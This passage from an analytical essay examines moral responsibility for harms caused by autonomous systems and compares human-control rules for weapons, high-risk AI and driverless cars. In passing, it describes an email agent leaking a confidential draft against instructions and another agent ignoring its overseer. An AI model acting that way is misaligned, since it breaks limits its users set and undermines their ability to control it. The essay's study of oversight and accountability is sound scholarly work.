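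She might also know that she cannot predict what the robot will learn. She is then responsible for releasing an unpredictable machine into a home with small children, whatever it does. This reply is strong for toys, which nobody needs, but weaker for the cancer program, where refusing to accept any unpredictability would leave patients without a diagnosis.

These replies cover many cases, but there may still be harms that no careful designer could have usefully described. If nobody can understand what a system may do, it fails the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can tell people not to use it. If someone uses it anyway and a child is hurt, the condition explains why responsibility is hard to find, but it does not make any designer responsible.

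### From blame to acceptable risk

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides writers on the responsibility gap into "fatalists", who think nothing can close it, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with whatever uncertainty remains. Proposals for new kinds of responsibility fall between the two. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp went further than most deflationists in 2023, arguing that responsibility gaps do not exist and that people should worry about control gaps instead.

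They reason that a responsibility gap would require a harm for which blame is appropriate even though nobody deserves it. Suppose a machine injures someone. If its designers, manufacturers and regulators all took proper care, the injury is a blameless accident. If one of them did not, that person is indirectly to blame. Neither case leaves a gap, because blame is appropriate only where someone deserves it.

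The real danger, in their view, is a machine that poses more risk than is morally acceptable. A responsible person controls her actions by responding to reasons. A machine has only causal control over its actions, but its designers should make it behave as if it also responded to reasons. A control gap exists when the machine falls short of this standard and therefore poses an unacceptable risk. The designers of the robot pet should have asked how often and how hard it would hit a child before they asked who would be to blame.

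This reasoning is persuasive about ordinary accidents. When a well-maintained lift fails for reasons no engineer could have known, people may be angry, but that does not mean anybody deserves their anger. The reasoning is less persuasive about the surrendering soldiers. Sparrow holds that killing in war is permissible only if someone takes responsibility for it, and a low rate of wrongful killing does not meet that requirement. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would have to reject the requirement, which may be reasonable, but they have not shown that the killings Sparrow describes resemble a lift failure.

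Their proposal therefore largely replaces the question of who is responsible with a question about risk. Engineers can work on that question before anyone is hurt, and finding a scapegoat cannot settle it. An operator matters only if she lowers the risk. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator who approves a weapon that wrongly attacks a bulldozer once in 60 missions is making a moral judgement, and the people harmed may want to know her reasons.

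### Answering without being at fault

People are answerable for a harm if others can demand an explanation and a justification from them, and blameworthy if they deserve resentment or censure. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that people can be answerable even when they did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, apply his idea of strict moral answerability to AI agents. On this view, the demand for an answer comes first, and blame is fitting only if the answer is bad.

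Suppose the research-group leader's email agent gives away a confidential draft in a kind of exchange that had never occurred before. She had forbidden it to share drafts and had checked its work carefully. The colleague who wrote the draft can still demand an answer, because protecting such work is part of the leader's role. She might justify what happened by showing that the agent did nothing wrong, or admit that it did but excuse herself because she could not have known. She could also argue that the harm fell outside her role, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these is true, she should apologise.

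In law, strict liability makes a person liable for what she did whether or not she was careless or meant harm. Strict answerability also applies regardless of fault, but it imposes a duty to explain rather than a penalty.

David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, they had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that a person who had no opportunity to respond at the moment of the harm may still have had an earlier one, to take precautions against harms of that type. The group leader took such precautions when she wrote the agent's instructions. She took them because leaks are bad, so she was already responding to the reasons against leaks.

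Kiener's reply also helps answer Vargas's objection, because it does not require anyone to foresee a particular chain of events. The designer of the robot pet could have guarded against collisions, so she must answer to the child's parents even if no one could have foreseen that it would gallop. She may have an excellent excuse, but she cannot say that the accident has nothing to do with her.

A person is strictly answerable for a harm only if their role covers it. A driver clearly has a duty to guard against collisions, but the duties of someone who publishes a free program that strangers then build into a robot are unclear. Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising agents, so it does not establish who answers for a weapon that hundreds of engineers and officers handled. They do say that answerability need not be divided, so the group leader and the company that sold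 her the agent may each owe a full account of the same leak.

Whether strict answerability solves the problem depends on what people thought was missing. Sparrow wanted the relatives of the dead to know who was responsible and what her reasons were. Strict answerability gives them a person who must explain why she released the weapon and what limits she set. She cannot give them reasons for bombing the surrendering soldiers, because she had none. Baum and colleagues hold that the relatives still have a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct the machine's decision, but "we do not know" is a poor answer. Strict answerability also provides nobody to punish and leaves open who should pay compensation. It closes one real gap by settling who owes an explanation. Its supporters agree with Hindriks and Veluwenkamp that no blame is missing where everyone was careful.

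### Blaming the nearest person

The worry so far has been that nobody will be responsible if there is no operator, but when there is one, the wrong person may be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of a person, usually the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened.

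Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was shut. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. She also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. The pilots and the Three Mile Island operators did make serious mistakes, but Elish objects that attention settled on those mistakes rather than on the design choices that made them likely.

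Sparrow described a related problem in 2007. In his example, software interprets a fighter pilot's radar and shows her each aircraft as an icon marked as friend or foe. She makes the final decision to fire, so she has the direct relationship that many people want. But if the icon is wrong, she has destroyed a friendly aircraft by relying on software she had no time to check. Sparrow asks whether she is responsible, and suggests that the decisions that led to hers matter just as much.

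This pilot did not know the relevant fact and had no realistic way to discover it. By the control and knowledge conditions in Matthias's gap argument, she is no more responsible than the operator of the Mars rover. Unlike that operator, she had her finger on the trigger, so an inquiry will be able to name her in its report. A direct relationship can therefore hide a responsibility gap by making someone who does not meet the conditions appear responsible.

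The safety driver in Tempe is a less clear-cut example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road and deserved some blame. But prosecutors charged only her, although Uber had made her the last safeguard. An operator who is partly at fault can still be in a moral crumple zone if she bears much more than her share of the blame.

Strict answerability could make this worse in practice. If whoever holds a certain role must answer for a harm, a company can give that role to its most junior employee. Baum and colleagues would say that the company must also answer, and that owing an explanation is not the same as being to blame, but newspapers and juries may not make that distinction.

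Supporters of the direct requirement who want someone to be responsible for each death therefore need an operator who had the information, time and authority to prevent it. If she had only three seconds and a misleading display, the person who designed the display or set the deadline had a better opportunity to prevent the death, perhaps a year earlier.

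## What laws and policies require of operators

Most existing rules do not require an operator with the information, time and authority to prevent a wrongful death. American policy and the UN draft on autonomous weapons allow people to exercise control before launch. The EU's AI Act requires someone who can stop a high-risk system while it runs, but seldom requires anyone to approve what the system does. British and German law allow cars with no driver and assign the driver's duties to a company or a remote supervisor.

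### Judgment without an operator

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The phrase does not specify when either group must exercise that judgment.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department regulates such weapons but does not forbid them, so an operator need not take part in the attack. In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, the US government explained that human judgment meant wider involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and did not require manual control of it.

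Most of the safeguards apply in advance. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The commander's munition cannot contact anyone, so it would have to break off. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

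The department exempts some supervised weapons from the review, such as those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks while an operator can override them. It thus treats the operator's ability to override as a partial substitute for reviewing the weapon in advance. The Patriot shootings are a reason to doubt that substitute, since those crews could have held fire but lacked the information to know they should.

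In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the department in effect already applies a standard of meaningful human control, though in a disjointed form. DiNapoli wants it to adopt that standard openly and stop talking about humans in or on the loop, because which term applies depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it includes only managing speed and distance. An organisation could therefore satisfy a rule that requires only a "human in the loop" by redefining the process.

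Wood's claim about current practice is plausible if his account of meaningful human control is right, but it fails under Article 36's original version of the concept, which required an operator to start each attack.

Some American rules for particular uses are stricter. DiNapoli cites a 2024 White House framework that prohibits agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. He also quotes a colonel who, speaking about small unmanned aircraft, told reporters in 2021 that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". That limit came from the rules of engagement. Such rules can therefore require an operator in a given campaign even though the directive doesn't, and whoever writes them can drop the requirement without changing the directive.

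### The UN draft

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. From 2024 to 2026, its group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a draft that its chair revised during the talks. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law.

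The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A rule that an operator must take part in them would therefore ban the whole category, and the draft bans only some of it. It prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For the rest, states "should" ensure judgement and control through measures that include the following:

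- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only

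The measure on deactivation comes closest to requiring a supervisor, but its "and/or" wording means a timer would be enough. The commander's munition could meet the whole list if it had a timer and she confined it to military vehicles in a bounded area.

The draft also has a counterpart to the tracing condition, under which states should use testing, guidance and training to make sure people understand what a weapon can and cannot do. But the draft does not require any one person to have all the necessary understanding, so it would not close the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven saw between programmers who know a weapon's faults and commanders who answer for its use.

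Campaigners thought the draft was too weak. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft required states to ensure human control but did not prohibit systems that inherently lack it. A state could therefore field such a system and argue that its other precautions met the requirement.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records two smaller changes in this version. The chair replaced "user" with "operator" and moved the passage on human control from the part that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. The second change was sensitive because several states insist that the law of war contains no separate duty of human control.

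### "Directly or indirectly"

In 2025 the chair asked delegates whether "context-appropriate" control could include control that people exercise before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will. The group returned to the question at its final session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026 according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The main record of the argument is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a software-generated transcript of the audio, so its exact words are less reliable than its substance.

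The chair proposed that humans could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Ireland proposed also requiring that people remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation.

Singapore replied that Ireland's words seemed to imply constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway read Ireland's words differently. It argued that the law of war requires constant care, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. If the law requires a new assessment at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. If Norway is right, a commander may release a munition she cannot recall only when she has little reason to expect that she will need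 to make a new assessment before it strikes.

Pakistan found a loophole in the chair's proviso. A state could meet its whole duty by determining in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no power to restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A commander may plan with great care and still be unable to act once the weapon is in the air.

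Israel raised the opposite objection. It thought that even the chair's wording might require a human determination for each use, and that people can exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters and mission planning. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a position between these. It held that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. This is control of an outcome, much as Himmelreich defines it. The Red Cross also insisted that every listed measure was compulsory, while Israel and Canada regarded the measures as options to choose from.

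States disagreed even about word order after the chair changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that someone must keep controlling the system while it operates. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it would let readers suppose that a machine could control itself.

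### What states adopted in 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it a few days later at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said one element of the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law in armed conflict. The report is not binding, and Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

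The late changes mostly weakened the text. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep provisions that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but those words were gone by the end of the week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final version also omits design and development and ethical considerations, and blames Russia and the United States, among others. Dropping the requirements for predictability and explainability particularly weakens control in advance, because a commander who cannot call a weapon back depends entirely on predicting what it will do.

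Hours before states adopted the text, the chair and one delegation, Türkiye, stated their understandings of it on the record in a formal meeting. Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The chair asked for further speakers, and there were none. One state's statement cannot settle the meaning of a text that all of them adopted, but Norway and Pakistan, which had pressed for stronger wording, also accepted that control need not be constant and direct.

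At the same meeting, the chair explained that the group understood its description of these weapons to cover a system that chooses for itself which objects to attack within a category of targets. He contrasted a category with a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified. Amoroso and Tamburrini made nearly the same distinction when they accepted a Brimstone salvo against a chosen column of tanks but not a Brimstone searching a kill box.

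The Convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of the year, a deadline that In den Bosch had expected states to miss, as ThePrint reported.

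For now, states have only the general law of war and a non-binding text, and neither expressly requires an operator to be present during an attack. A treaty could still add such a requirement, though the September text gives negotiators little basis for one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, meaning the company that develops it, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (Article 14). The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). High-risk systems include many of those used to sort job applicants, assess claims for public benefits and help courts research the law. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

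As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to

- understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in a particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

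Article 14 requires these abilities, which make a person a "switch" in Baum and Laux's terms, but for most systems it doesn't require anyone to be a "gate" who approves each output. A recruiter, for example, must be able to reject a program's ranking of applicants, but she doesn't have to examine every applicant who came last.

The item on automation bias looks weak given the experimental results. Programmers who knew that the supplied checks covered only basic functions still missed most of the hidden defects. But the word "effectively" gives a regulator some basis for demanding evidence that the oversight works. Green wanted agencies to provide such evidence before they bought an algorithm.

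Remote biometric identification is the exception. It uses AI to recognise people at a distance without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in a station with a list of suspects. Under the EU AI Act, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, presumably because separate checks are less likely to miss the same errors. The exemption is large, since EU or national law can remove this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are among the settings where a false match could do the most damage.

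None of these duties applied in late 2026. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

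### Can control in advance satisfy Article 14?

The research-group leader's email agent is probably not a high-risk system, but an agent that screens job applications would be. An employer might write a normative agenda for the screening agent, read its logs each Friday and otherwise leave it alone. Baum and colleagues hold that such anticipatory oversight is "arguably in line with" Article 14.

Whether someone is overseeing a system can depend on what counts as the period of use. Baum and colleagues place human oversight in the period when the system is in use, and distinguish it from design reviews, audits and other checks over the system's life. They count the whole cycle of specifying, running and inspecting as part of that period. On this view, the employer who revises the agenda on Friday is overseeing a system in use, even though it is not processing any applications at that moment.

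Other parts of the Act give this reading some support. Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into a system before they sell it, and the measures required depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. A recital, which guides interpretation without imposing duties, mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

The argument against relies on the list of abilities. Someone who only reads logs on Fridays cannot interrupt the agent on Tuesday or decide "in any particular situation" to disregard an output she has not seen. She may be able to reverse a rejection, but not if the job has gone to someone else. Under the same recital, the system should also respond to its human operator, so an agent with no working stop control would probably fail. A high-risk system that ignored its overseer, as Summer Yue's email agent did, would be hard to defend under the article.

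The agenda that Baum and colleagues propose is less open to this objection because it includes triggers that bring a person back during the run. If the employer also has a stop button that works without the agent's cooperation, she has the main powers on the list, although she seldom uses them. It is still unclear whether waiting for an alert counts as monitoring "duly", and courts are unlikely to settle the question before the duties apply.

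### Cars without drivers

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars that need type approval, which the EU regulates under separate legislation. Britain and Germany have changed the driver's legal role the most.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A car that is safe only because someone watches the road cannot pass this test, so a company could not get authorisation for the arrangement Uber used in Tempe. The government must also set safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

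The Act divides the driver's former duties among three parties:

- **The authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for whether the vehicle continues to drive safely and lawfully. It must be of good repute, have sound finances and be capable of meeting its obligations.
- **The user-in-charge** sits where she could drive, in vehicles that need such a person. She has to take over when the car asks her to, after a period long enough for her to do so. Until that period ends, she has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives.
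- **The licensed operator** takes responsibility for journeys with no user-in-charge, and has to detect problems and respond to them. The Act leaves the details to regulations.

Managers as well as the company can be prosecuted for withholding safety information from the regulator or giving false safety information. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

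The immunity addresses the moral crumple zone more directly than any of the other rules, because a person who was not driving cannot be blamed for the driving, even if she was sitting at the wheel. But she loses the immunity as soon as the handover period ends, and if she has spent an hour reading, she may have poor awareness of the traffic. The immunity therefore protects her adequately only if the regulator makes the handover period long enough.

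Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate it during operation and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle must first stop safely. It then sends the supervisor proposed manoeuvres, along with the data she needs to assess them, and she decides whether it may proceed. She must also switch the vehicle off when it signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if it has stopped for safety. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop by itself.

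The vehicle must also refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it, and remain in or return to its safe state. German law therefore ranks safety above the most immediate human command, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rules did for Lucy in the fog. This rule would not have protected the firefighters' hose, because the route the employee approved put nobody on the road in danger.

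### The regimes compared

| Regime | When someone must be able to act | Power | Role | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Before release, and later if the weapon needs further input to continue | Judgment over the use of force, with limits on time and area | Commanders and operators | Wood's limits set in advance |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Before release, and later unless the weapon deactivates itself | Anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | A responsible chain of command | Wood's limits, with some of the tracing condition |
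| EU Article 14, most systems | While the system is in use | Override its output, intervene or stop it | People whom the deployer assigns | Direct requirement, in the form that asks only for a power to stop |
| EU Article 14, remote biometric identification | After a match and before anyone acts on it | Confirm or reject the match | Two competent people | Direct requirement, in the form that asks for approval |
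| UK, with a user-in-charge | After the car asks her to take over | Drive | A person in the car, with the company answerable until then | Responsiveness to reasons, with a human in reserve |
| UK, no user-in-charge | During the journey, when a problem arises | Detect the problem and respond | A licensed operator | Nyholm's supervising partner |
| Germany | At any time during operation | Approve manoeuvres and deactivate | A technical supervisor | Anticipatory oversight with triggers and a power to stop |

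The laws only loosely resemble the theories of control, since lawmakers were settling practical disputes and not choosing between theories. The British Act sets a standard for how a vehicle responds to the road, much like the tracking condition. But it places responsibility on a company without requiring any one person there to understand the whole system, so an authorised car could still fail the tracing condition.

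The table also shows an odd difference. Once Article 14 applies, a European employer will need to be able to halt a program that ranks job applicants, while the UN draft would allow an army to release a munition that nobody can call back. This is partly because halting a recruitment program does little harm, whereas an enemy may jam or take over the link that lets a commander recall a munition. That risk justifies some weapons without a link. It is a poor reason for letting them search for long, because the draft's alternative to a stop command is a weapon that shuts itself down, and the draft sets no numerical time limit for doing so.
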